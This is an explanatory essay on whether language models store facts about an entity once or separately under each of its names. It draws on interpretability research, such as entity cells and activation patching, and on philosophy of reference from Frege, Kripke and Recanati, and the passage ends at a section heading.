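If a model gives the same birthplace for Vesna Quill and Greta Almonsen, two names for one person, its answers alone can't show whether it stores one copy of the fact or two. Researchers can learn more by comparing the numbers the model computes while it processes each name. If the numbers are much the same, the model can read the fact from one place, but if they stay different, it is more likely that the model stores the fact separately for each name.

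### From tokens to an entity

A model usually receives a name as several tokens. GPT-J receives the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". In every layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while another called the MLP processes each token's numbers separately. Because information moves only from left to right, the last token, "nea", is the only one of these four that can combine information from the whole name.

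Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced what happens next in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. They describe three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the entity to the last token of its name. When the researchers translated GPT-J's numbers for "Joe Montana" back into tokens, the top ones included "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 removed about 88% of such related tokens, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.
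2. Information about the type of fact, such as which sport someone plays, moves to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers brings the requested attribute from the name to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2, this update pointed directly to the answer for 68% of the facts.

Recall from an alias could fail at the first of these steps if the alias's last token doesn't gather the information that the canonical name's last token does. The study can't show how often this happens because it covers only correct answers.

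To study how tokens become a unit, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained small programs to identify a token and the ones before it from the model's internal representation of that token. Within a few layers, the programs became much less accurate at the last token of a name like "Star Wars", but not at most other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the spelling with a representation of the thing named. They tested only entities the model knew, so the result may not hold for obscure names.

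In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt asking Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of multi-token words correctly using hidden states from the best layers, but failed to repeat 23% of them from any layer. The researchers also split ordinary words into pieces and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the original word. At the best layer, the two matched for over 80% of correctly spelled words but only about 40% of those with a typo. A misspelled name may therefore often produce a different representation from the correct one.

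*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far, showing that how a word is split into tokens affects what the model predicts next. Llama 2 7B continues "ad" + "vanced" much as it continues the whole word, for instance with "technology", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word. By copying activations between successful and failed splits, Busigin and Pinter found that attention in an early layer passes a small signal from the earlier token to the last one, where the MLP combines it with the last token's activations. Twelve models worked this way, mostly within the first 6 to 30% of their layers.

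The combination was also gradual. As Busigin and Pinter raised the MLP's contribution from zero to its normal level, the result grew steadily more like the whole word. If names work similarly, a model could partially recognise one. But the study covered only words that also exist as a single token, which excludes most full names.

Even if a model represents a name as a single unit, it may not link that name to an entity it knows. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, report that models can regenerate multi-token names from internal representations even for entities absent from their training. A model might therefore combine the tokens of "Jack Back" into one representation and still not connect the name to David Guetta.

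### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that each respond to one entity, which they call entity cells. A neuron here is a small part of an MLP layer that detects one pattern in a token's numbers and adds another pattern to them. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

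They chose 200 popular entities and searched seven models, three of them from the Qwen family. They gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation, a, at the last token of the name. To put neurons on the same scale, they subtracted each neuron's average activation on 399 general prompts, μ, and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts, σ:

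z = (a − μ) / σ

They then gave each neuron a stability score over all the prompts about the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A tiny constant in both denominators prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has z values of 8, 9 and 10 on three prompts, and another has 2, 9 and 16. Both average 9, but the first scores about 99 and the second about 14. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers, where the work on token combination suggests they would be.

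The score can be misleading when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues report using only two per entity. A neuron with z values of 1.000 and 1.001 would score about 2,000, far above a neuron that responds strongly but varies a little. The model has roughly half a million neurons, so some such coincidences are likely. They can't explain most of the candidates, though, because the instruction-tuned version of the model had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and further training would probably have disturbed such exact matches. Still, a high score means little until an experiment shows that the neuron has an effect.

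#### Suppressing a cell

In the first experiment, the researchers multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number, so that the cell subtracted its usual pattern instead of adding it. When they set Barack Obama's cell to −3 times its normal activation, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression damaged recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model generally.

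Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but setting their activations to zero would test this better than reversing them. Reversing a neuron's activation could cancel information about Obama that other neurons had supplied, and recall would then fail even if the model could retrieve the fact without that neuron.

#### Activating a cell without the name

The second experiment replaced the name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". The researchers inserted the average numbers for all the entities at the X and then activated one entity's cell there. They counted the result as a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

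When the questions used the real name, the model met this standard on 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 remaining entities. On those 109, activating the matching neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when another entity's neuron, or none, was activated. Activating the top five neurons instead of one raised the number of successful entities only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

The researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best. They acknowledge that this makes the result optimistic. Picking the best of nine can't account for the whole effect, because nine independent tries with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that one neuron can bring up several facts about a famous entity in this model. It doesn't test aliases, because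 the question no longer contains the entity's name.

### Whether aliases reach the same cell

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with different forms of the same name. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The researchers interpret these neurons as giving access to an entity's identity rather than to a particular string.

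The FBI and Paris results are the strongest part of this evidence, because an acronym shares no words with its full form and names in different scripts don't even share letters. The misspellings of Obama's name keep most of its letters, so they are less informative. But all three entities are extremely famous, and training text must connect "FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation" very often.

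The researchers' list of neurons also suggests that names with shared words can lead to the same neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B, Troy shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, Japan with Empire of Japan, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured activations at the last token. The only other such pair on the list, Mexico and New Mexico, has different neurons. The last word alone therefore doesn't determine the neuron, but three matches in four pairs are hard to reconcile with each entity having its own neuron.

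These neurons might respond to a topic rather than to a particular entity, since Atlético has a lot to do with Madrid. Madrid and Atlético both passed the suppression test, so passing it doesn't show that a neuron is specific to one entity.

A better test would compare two rates. The first is how often two names for the same entity share a neuron when they have no words in common, like "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The second is how often names for two different entities share a neuron when they have words in common. If neurons respond to the entity rather than to the words in its name, the first rate should be clearly higher.

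In other model families, the evidence is weaker throughout.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Entities that also passed injection | Other forms of a name with the same top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) | Most, in the three cases shown |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 (13%) | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 (36%) | 30% |

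Here an entity passed injection if activating its cells raised the probability of the answer far enough. The percentages in the last column come from few attempts, but in all four models, at most half of the other forms led to the same neuron. OLMo did well on injection, but its cells were less selective than Qwen's, because suppressing them also affected the control entity. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as dependent on the model.

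Two names could share a representation even if their top neurons differ. A model could spread its representation of an entity over hundreds of neurons, and the two names could then produce nearly the same overall pattern with a different neuron ranked first. To tell whether the representations are separate, researchers have to compare the whole patterns.

### Comparing whole representations

Using about 160,000 sentences that mention entities, Sakata and colleagues measured whether the models' internal representations at the last token of each name formed a separate cluster for each entity. A score of 1 means perfect separation. When the researchers varied how much an entity's names differed in spelling, five models had overall scores of 0.66 to 0.8, well above those of simpler word representations. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.3 at the start to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declined.

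The models did bring different names together early, but clustering weakened when the names had little spelling in common. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on such names, which include those of the basketball club Saski Baskonia, once known as Taugrés. The sentences may also have made the task easier than an ordinary question would. The model read each sentence twice before the researchers recorded its internal representations, so a sentence about a Basque basketball game could help it identify "Taugrés" much more than the question "When was Taugrés founded?" would.

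Sakata and colleagues then checked whether the difference appeared in the model's answers. They had the model complete statements about an organisation, such as when it was founded, using its various names. The most common answer made up 71% of answers on average for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names. This is consistent with poorly connected representations causing inconsistent answers, but the two groups could also differ in how well the model had learned facts about them.

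Other researchers have looked for features that two names share. A sparse autoencoder is a program that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses these features to match different terms for the same concept. For terms from databases and other formal vocabularies, a correct match usually depended on one or two rare features. Features active on fewer than one in a thousand tokens supplied 87 to 94% of the measured similarity. This shows that different strings can activate the same specific feature. The figures cover only correct matches, so they don't show how often two names share no such feature.

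*IRIS* (2026), a method for finding the same entity in two databases, hints, however, that different names can lead to different representations. It extracts a representation from each of an entity's names and averages them, on the grounds that the names carry complementary information. The average would add nothing if every name produced the same representation.

### How famous names can connect while rare aliases fail

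A model can have a shared representation for "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and still answer a question correctly for only one of "David Guetta" and "Jack Back". It has to learn each connection from text, and it has far more chances to learn the first than the second. Consistent with this, Nishida and colleagues found that answers change less often with spelling variants than with alternative names, and Sakata's clusters were tighter for names that look alike.

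A rare alias could fail to prompt recall of a fact even if the model has one representation of the entity. For example, the alias might activate that representation too weakly, which would fit the gradual process that Busigin and Pinter observed for words.

The model might also activate the entity's representation too late. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies models that can take an image of an entity instead of its name. Their underlying language models retrieve facts through early MLP layers at the tokens of a written name. Three LLaVA models, built by training those language models to accept images, failed to use these layers when the entity appeared as a picture. An obscure alias could cause the same problem if the model identifies the entity only after the layers that retrieve facts about it.

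Recall can also fail after the model has identified the entity. Even for the 131 entities whose cells passed the suppression test, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 42% of the questions correctly under the canonical name. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports a similar problem across languages. Questions in other languages don't sufficiently activate the process a model uses to recall facts in English, and adding a suitable vector to the model's activations produces more correct answers. The model had stored the facts but failed to retrieve them, as shared storage with name-dependent access would predict. However, those failures seemed to come more from trouble recognising the task and the type of fact than from the name.

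A model could still store facts separately under each name when an alias is rare, because it need not store facts the same way for every entity. Evidence from famous entities doesn't show what happens with "Jack Back", so researchers need to test aliases for which recall fails.

### Copying activations from one name to the other

The most direct experiment is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal numbers from one run of the model into another. Ruscio and Thompson did this between two prompt formats. The same procedure works for two names:

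1. Find questions that the model reliably answers correctly under the canonical name and incorrectly under the alias.
2. Ask each question under the canonical name and save the numbers at the last token of the name after every layer.
3. Ask the same question under the alias, but replace the numbers at its last token with the saved ones. Repeat this for each layer separately.
4. Do the reverse, copying from the alias into the question that uses the canonical name.
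5. Repeat both with numbers from an unrelated entity as a control.

No published study appears to have checked whether a canonical name and an alias for which recall fails lead to the same representation inside the model. Related experiments show that such a check is feasible and what can go wrong with it.

Names can have different numbers of tokens, which makes it harder to copy activations from one to the other. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), copying the activations at all of a name's tokens undid about 90% of the effect of swapping names when done at layers up to the middle, but none of it by the last layer. This worked only when both names had the same number of tokens. Copying the activations at only the last token avoids this restriction, but the rest of the question can still draw on the alias's earlier tokens, such as "Jack", so researchers should also block attention to those.

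The control with an unrelated entity is essential because copying numbers can restore the format of the output, which doesn't depend on the entity. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), numbers copied from the end of a matching sentence restored the expected format more than 99% of the time. Numbers from a sentence about a different fact did equally well, and numbers from a sentence beginning "The weather today is" did almost as well. The control entity also needs a different right answer. Numbers from any other DJ might correct the answer about Jack Back's occupation, so it is better to ask about his birthplace.

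Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, provide a good model for this analysis. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in another language, and copied internal activations from the English run into the failing one. As a control, they copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. Copying from the matching question corrected more answers than copying from an unrelated one, especially in certain middle layers. For aliases, the equivalent measure would be the share of failures corrected by copying from a prompt that uses the canonical name, minus the share corrected by copying from a prompt about an unrelated entity.

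A test of whether two names lead to one representation should keep the wording of the question exactly the same. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, recorded how a model's internal values changed when one entity replaced another in a question, then added that change to the model's values for a question about a different type of fact. A perfect result would have matched the effect of replacing the name in the second question. In small Qwen and Llama models, the copied change removed a little under half of the error that came from predicting no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the share removed rose from 22% to about 60% when the researchers restored a special token that normally opens the model's input. A weak result could therefore reflect the set-up rather than the names.

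#### What each hypothesis predicts

Copying the numbers the model computes at the canonical name to the alias can't decide between the two main hypotheses. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that swapping these numbers for two subjects has about the same effect as swapping their names in the text. Giving "Jack Back" the numbers for "David Guetta" is therefore much like asking about David Guetta, and it should correct the answer however the model stores the fact. If copying does correct the answer, it shows that the problem lies in what the model computed at the alias, and that the rest of the process works.

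The reverse copy is more informative if the researchers sort facts by the name the training text uses for them. The text gives the invented singer's birthplace mostly under "Greta Almonsen" and probably describes her singing mostly under "Vesna Quill". If the model stores facts separately under each name, the numbers for "Greta Almonsen" should carry her birthplace but not her occupation. If both names lead to shared storage, a weak alias should carry both facts less well.

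As a further step, the researchers would strengthen the representation that the alias already produces. They would subtract the average activations for unrelated people from the alias's activations and enlarge the difference, without copying anything from the canonical name. If the alias points weakly to the right entity, this might be enough for the model to recall the fact.

| Hypothesis | Canonical name copied into the failing alias | Alias copied into the question with the canonical name | Alias's own numbers strengthened |
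|---|---|---|---|
| Name-indexed storage | The right answer returns | The model loses facts that the text states only under the canonical name but keeps those it states under the alias | No improvement |
| Entity-indexed storage | There are few real failures to correct | No loss | Little to improve |
| Shared storage with name-dependent access | The right answer returns | The model loses some facts, whichever name the text uses for them, but does better than with an unrelated entity | The right answer often returns |

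The third column is the best place to look for a difference, if the researchers know which name the text used for each fact. They could count the uses of each name in open training data or control which name appears by using invented biographies. They should also include facts that the model gets right under both names, because testing only failures would leave out the facts that the model recalls well from the alias.

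Strengthening the alias could produce results that look like shared storage even in a model that stores facts by name, because it could help the model recall the other name first, without writing it out, and reach the fact that way. The second stage of the experiment with two names per person would help distinguish this indirect recall from shared storage.

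## Comparing the failures with human cases of one thing known under two names

People also miss facts because of names. Someone may know that Vesna Quill, the invented singer, comes from Bergen but not know where Greta Almonsen comes from, because nobody has told them that the two are the same woman. Philosophers have discussed such cases for more than a century, and researchers have since applied their ideas to language models. The models are unusual in that they can identify two names as belonging to one person and still give different answers for each name.

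### Frege's puzzle

The German logician Gottlob Frege set out the puzzle in 1892. The ancient Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Nobody learns anything from the sentence "Hesperus is Hesperus", but astronomers had to discover that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. This is puzzling if a name means only the object it refers to, because both sentences would then mean that Venus is Venus.

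Frege, in *On Sense and Reference*, concluded that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the object itself, and the sense contains the way the name presents it. In his example from geometry, three lines, a, b and c, meet at one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" refer to the same point but present it differently, so a person who learns that they are the same gains knowledge. Someone who believes something of Hesperus and denies it of Phosphorus can therefore be rational, because they don't know that the two names refer to the same object.

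In *A Puzzle About Belief*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1979) argues against treating a name's sense as a description that the speaker connects with it, such as "the bright star in the evening". He points out that many people could say of Cicero only that he was a famous Roman orator, and would say the same of Tully, another name for him. They can still wonder whether Cicero and Tully were one orator or two. Many people would also describe both Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann as leading physicists, and those are two different men.

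Similarly, a model that describes both David Guetta and Jack Back as DJs may have connected the names, or it may treat them as two different DJs.

### Pierre and London

Kripke's main example is Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a city called Londres and comes to accept "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translation. He comes to accept "London is not pretty", but he never withdraws the French sentence, because he doesn't realise that Londres is the city he lives in.

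Kripke then applies two principles that seem obvious. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence after thinking about it believes what it states. The second is that an accurate translation of a true sentence is also true. It follows that Pierre believes London is pretty, given what he accepts in French, and also believes it is not, given what he accepts in English.

There are four possible verdicts, and Kripke finds a problem with each:

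- Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty. But he hasn't changed his mind about anything he said in France.
- Pierre doesn't believe that London is not pretty. But if an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be just like his neighbours, who do believe it, and a shock that destroys memories can't give him a new belief.
- Pierre has neither belief. This combines the two previous problems.
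- Pierre has both beliefs. He would then be contradicting himself, yet he could be a brilliant logician and still be unable to notice. In Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

Kripke offers no solution. In a variation of the story, Pierre had accepted in France that if New York is pretty, so is London. Together with his English belief that London is not pretty, this implies that New York is not pretty either. Pierre can't combine the two beliefs to reach that conclusion, because he holds one under the name "Londres" and the other under "London".

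Pierre could associate the same description with both names and still not realize that they name the same city. He might have learned in each language that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, but suppose that "Angleterre" and "England" are different countries, each with its own palace.

### Mental files

The theory of mental files offers a way to understand such cases. It holds that a person keeps what they know about a thing in a file and can freely combine facts within that file. In *Mental Files*, François Recanati (2021), a French philosopher who developed the theory, gives the real example of the novelist Romain Gary, who used the pen name Émile Ajar. A reader who doesn't know that they are the same man has two files for him, and might think that Ajar is a genius and that Gary is past his best.

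According to Recanati's *Mental Files and Identity*, someone who knows that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read can't yet conclude that some bald man was well-read, because the two facts are in different mental files. Accepting that Cicero is Tully links the files, so information can pass between them. The files don't have to merge straight away, because the person may not be certain of the identity, and a link is easier to undo than a merger.

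Another case shows that someone can have a great deal of information and still be unable to use it. Perry (2007), in *"Borges and I" and "I"*, adapts a story by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda about a soldier, George H., who loses his memory in battle. He later studies history and writes a biography of a missing war hero without realizing that he is the hero. He reads that George H. was born in Brooklyn but doesn't conclude that he himself was born there. He keeps the facts he has collected under the name "George H.", separate from his file of what he knows about himself.

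The three hypotheses about how models store facts can also be pictured as files. Name-indexed storage is like having a separate file for each name, and entity-indexed storage is like having a single file with every name on its label. Shared storage with name-dependent access is also like having a single file, but someone who looks for it under a rare name often fails to find it. That failure is a problem of memory, whereas Recanati is mainly concerned with which inferences a thinker may draw.

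Recanati says it would be "incoherent" to accept that Cicero is Tully and still keep the information in the mental files for the two names separate, but language models sometimes seem to do this.

### A study based on Frege's distinction

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, applied Frege's distinction to GPT-3.5, using a version from June 2023. They reasoned that a model that understands what a question is about should give the same answer however the question presents it. They called this multisense consistency and measured it in four steps:

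1. Ask the model a set of questions in English.
2. Have the same model paraphrase the questions in English or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish.
3. Ask the model its own rewritten questions.
4. Calculate how often the two answers match, whether or not they are right.

The model wrote the second version itself, so its answers couldn't be inconsistent merely because someone else's paraphrase meant something different to it. The researchers also asked the original English questions twice to see how often answers changed by chance.

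The first questions covered simple facts, such as writers' birth years and the cities where companies have their headquarters. Except in arithmetic, the model was about equally accurate on every version of the questions, but its individual answers often changed. On questions about Olympic downhill skiing, its answers to the original and the English paraphrase matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the wording stayed the same. When asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, it answered Brigitte Oertli to one wording and Karin Dedler to the other.

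The researchers then used four established tests of language understanding. Consistency ranged from 51.2% to more than 90%, depending on the test and the language. It was lowest on XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, when the model had translated both the instructions and the sentences into German. Consistency was 88.5% when the model translated only the sentences and 57.9% when it translated only the instructions. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from how the model interpreted the task.

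Poor translation explains little of this inconsistency. Native speakers judged most of the translated instructions to be accurate. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's translations of the test material with existing reference translations, consistency fell in six of seven comparisons.

GPT-3.5 usually did better when the language of a question matched the country it was about. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. This would make sense if the training data discusses Dutch writers more often in Dutch, but the researchers couldn't check that data.

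The model was also more consistent when its original answer was right. Ohmer and colleagues argue that matching wrong answers would be better evidence of a shared understanding, since a model is unlikely to learn the same mistake separately in two languages. But default answers weaken this argument, because a model that answers "Milan" whenever it is unsure about an Italian company will make matching mistakes in every language, even if it hasn't connected what it learned in each one.

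The study doesn't test two names for one entity. In the factual questions, the researchers had the model rewrite only the sentence around the name, so Friedrich Schiller was "Friedrich Schiller" throughout. They also acknowledge that they use Frege's term loosely, since two expressions can have the same sense. A good translation is a plausible example. This makes the inconsistency stranger than Frege's puzzle, because recognizing that two such questions are equivalent doesn't require an astronomical discovery. GPT-3.5 wrote the equivalent question itself and still answered it differently. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since it comes from one model that is several generations old.

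### Whether a model's internal numbers are senses

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) compares Frege's senses with the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. Frege thought that speakers share senses, unlike the private images in their heads. He also held that a word can have a sense without referring to anything, as a fictional name does, and that the senses of the words determine the sense of the sentence. Schüle finds similar properties in a model's vectors. Anyone with access to the model can inspect them, a word can have one without referring to an object in the world, and the model builds its representation of a sentence from those of the words. However, a vector has meaning only through its relations to all the others.

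Reference is harder to find in a language model. Schüle argues that a model trained only on text has no direct connection to the things words refer to, though it might have an indirect one through the people who wrote the text.

Schüle makes an argument about concepts and doesn't test whether a model connects two names, but the argument fits one feature of the models' behaviour. If vectors are like senses, "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" can have different vectors even in a model that has learned they are the same man, just as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different senses even for an astronomer who knows that both are Venus.

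The comparison works less well for aliases that fail. Schüle quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's description of a sense as a way to determine the reference. If a model's vector for "Jack Back" contains nothing that leads to David Guetta, it is hard to see how it could be a sense of Guetta's name. If the vector leads to him only sometimes, it would have to be a sense to some degree, and Frege's theory doesn't provide for that.

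### Three differences between Pierre and a model

The table compares the philosophers' cases with two kinds of failure in models. Two names co-refer when they refer to the same thing.

| Case | Accepts that the names co-refer | Effect of being told | Effect of seeing or hearing the name more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's thinker or Pierre | No | Supplies the missing information for good | None, unless someone also states the identity |
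| Model that never learned the link | No, apart from guesses | Supplies the link for one conversation | Helps if some of the extra text links the names |
| Model that has the link but doesn't use it | Yes, when it gets both names | Acts as a reminder for one conversation | May make the link easier to use |

#### Accepting the identity

Some of the models' failures may be like Pierre's. Pythia-12B did hardly better than chance when asked whether two names refer to the same entity, so it may never have learned that Jack Back is David Guetta. But its answer that Jack Back is an actor looks more like a default guess, whereas Pierre bases his opinion of London on what he has seen.

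Other failures are unlike Pierre's problem, which would disappear if he could match "Londres" with "London". The larger models tested by Gallifant and colleagues could match a drug's two names, yet most of them still did worse with the brand name.

Whether such a model is incoherent in Recanati's sense depends on how it fails. A person is incoherent if they accept that Cicero is Tully, have in mind that Cicero was bald, and refuse to conclude that Tully was bald. Someone who hears "Tully" and doesn't think of Cicero has a lapse of memory. Most failures in recall tests look like lapses of memory, because the question contains only one of the names and none of the facts.

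In an experiment by Chen, Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. This is the closest of the failures to real incoherence, because the request contained both names and GPT-4 could recognise them as the same drug. Even here, compliance with the request may explain the response better than a failure to connect the names.

#### Being told

If someone tells Pierre that Londres is London, he will see at once that he must give up one of his opinions, and he will be able to draw the conclusion about New York. Telling a model also helps, but less reliably. In the translation study, adding the subject's English name to the question raised accuracy, but many errors remained. Some of these must concern facts the models had never learned, which no information about names could correct.

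Stating the identity may also help a model for a different reason than it helps Pierre. Pierre learns from it that the two names refer to the same city. If a model already affirms the identity, the statement adds no new information, so any improvement has to come from the reminder or from having the better-known name in the prompt. That improvement ends with the conversation, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas Pierre needs to be told only once.

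#### Failing by degrees

A single sentence saying that Hesperus is Phosphorus would help Frege's thinker, but hearing the name "Phosphorus" more often wouldn't. Models tend to be more accurate under more frequent aliases, though the relation is weak and not reliable in every model.

This doesn't yet show that the failures differ in kind from Pierre's. A common alias probably appears in more sentences that link it to the canonical name. Suppose a model either has the link for a given alias or lacks it, and has it for 90% of common aliases and 30% of rare ones. Average accuracy would rise smoothly with frequency, even though every failure came from the complete absence of a link.

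Evidence that a model can partly know an identity has to come from individual pairs of names. Gopal and colleagues found some in Qwen 2.5, which leaned towards "yes" for true pairs without always giving that answer. People can also be unsure of an identity, as Recanati allows, but usually because of the evidence. A model's score can change with the script the names are written in, which has no bearing on whether they belong to one person.

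### Words on the tip of the tongue and forgotten maiden names

Failures of memory may be a better comparison than Frege's puzzle. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, they know it but can't produce it, and a hint such as the first letter may bring it back. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that models recovered many stored facts once they could reason before answering. People also search for a missing word by thinking of related things, much as the models Gekhman and colleagues studied wrote down related facts.

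But tip-of-the-tongue failures usually run in the opposite direction from alias failures. The person can think of a man but can't recall his name, while a model that fails on "Jack Back" is given the name but can't recall facts about the man. The person also normally knows that something is missing, whereas Pythia-12B wrongly answered "actor".

A forgotten maiden name is a closer comparison. Suppose you learned years ago that your friend Anna Berg was called Anna Lund before she married. Someone asks you what Anna Lund studied, and you don't recognize the name. If they had asked whether Anna Lund and Anna Berg are the same person, you would have said yes. Once they remind you that they are, you remember that she studied law.

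This case matches the models on all three points. You accept that the two names refer to the same thing when you see both, a reminder is enough to make you use that fact, and you would have been less likely to forget it if you had heard the old name more often. Someone can affirm the identity and still fail to use it without being incoherent, because nothing in the question brought it to mind.

But unlike a model, you would probably remember the reminder for weeks, and you would be more likely to ask who Anna Lund is than to invent an answer. The second difference may partly reflect how researchers test models, since the worked examples in RedirectQA's prompts encourage a model to name an occupation whether or not it recognises the person.

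A model could behave the same way whether it stores one set of facts that only some names retrieve or separate facts under each name. The first possibility resembles the case of your friend, where you presumably had one set of memories that her old name no longer brought to mind.

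## Deciding whether the model has a belief about the entity

If you forget a friend's maiden name, you still have beliefs about your friend. It is less clear whether a model has a belief about David Guetta if it gives the right occupation for "David Guetta" and the wrong one for "Jack Back". The case against can be set out as an argument:

1. If a model believes something about an entity, that belief guides its answers whichever of the entity's names a question uses.
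2. Models often answer a question correctly under one name and incorrectly under another.
3. In those cases, therefore, the model has no belief about the entity, or has one only under a particular name.

Premise 2 is an observation, but it holds in fewer cases than there are flips, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. It also applies to only one fact at a time, since a model that misses Jack Back's occupation may still get his nationality right. Most of the disagreement is about premise 1.

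### Belief about a thing and belief under a name

Philosophers distinguish two ways of reporting a belief. A de re report (Latin for "about the thing") connects the believer with the thing itself, so changing the name used for the thing doesn't change whether the report is true. A de dicto report ("about what is said") includes the name or description under which the believer thinks of the thing, so changing the name can make the report false.

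Suppose the invented singer Vesna Quill has a neighbour who knows her only as Greta Almonsen and has heard that she comes from Bergen. He believes de re that Vesna Quill comes from Bergen, because she is the woman he has in mind. But he does not believe de dicto that "Vesna Quill comes from Bergen", and if you asked him about Quill, he would say he had never heard of her.

A person can also have a de dicto belief without a de re one. For example, anyone can believe that Norway's best-paid singer is a singer without having a particular person in mind. Some of the models' right answers may reflect only de dicto beliefs. A model that takes "dimicillin" for an antibiotic can't have a belief about a particular drug, because researchers made up the name.

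The neighbour would fail the test in premise 1, although he has a de re belief about the singer. So premise 1 is false if "belief" means de re belief, and also if it means de dicto belief, which involves a particular name. A more plausible version is that a belief guides answers under every name that the believer accepts for the entity. Under this version, the neighbour can still have the belief, because he doesn't know that Almonsen is Quill. This version is harder to apply to models, because their answers about whether two names refer to the same entity are unreliable.

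### Whether a model's words refer to the entity

A de re belief requires some connection with the thing itself, such as the one the neighbour has from meeting the singer. A model trained only on text has no connection of that kind.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that text may be enough to connect a word with a thing. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he makes a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. His word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself, even though Luke's only real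 belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

The names in a model's training text have the same kind of history. If this history is enough for a name to refer, a model that writes "Jack Back is an actor" has written a false sentence about David Guetta, whether or not it connects the two names. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether models belong to the community that uses the words, and they don't claim to have proved that the history is enough. Their argument covers only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything.

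*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's position doesn't follow directly from externalism, because a speaker who knows nothing about Peano can still intend to refer to him. On this view, if a model lacks such intentions, its words refer to nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and suggest that a simple, unspoken intention to use words as other people do may be enough, as it seems to be for young children. They leave open whether models have one.

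Another problem, raised in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), is that the history of a model's words may explain how they are connected to earlier human uses but leaves something out. For example, the name "Jack Back" has the same history in a model that links it to Guetta as in one that doesn't. Externalism could therefore show that a model's sentences are about Guetta whichever name they use, but not whether the model has one belief about him, two or none.

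### Standards for belief in a language model

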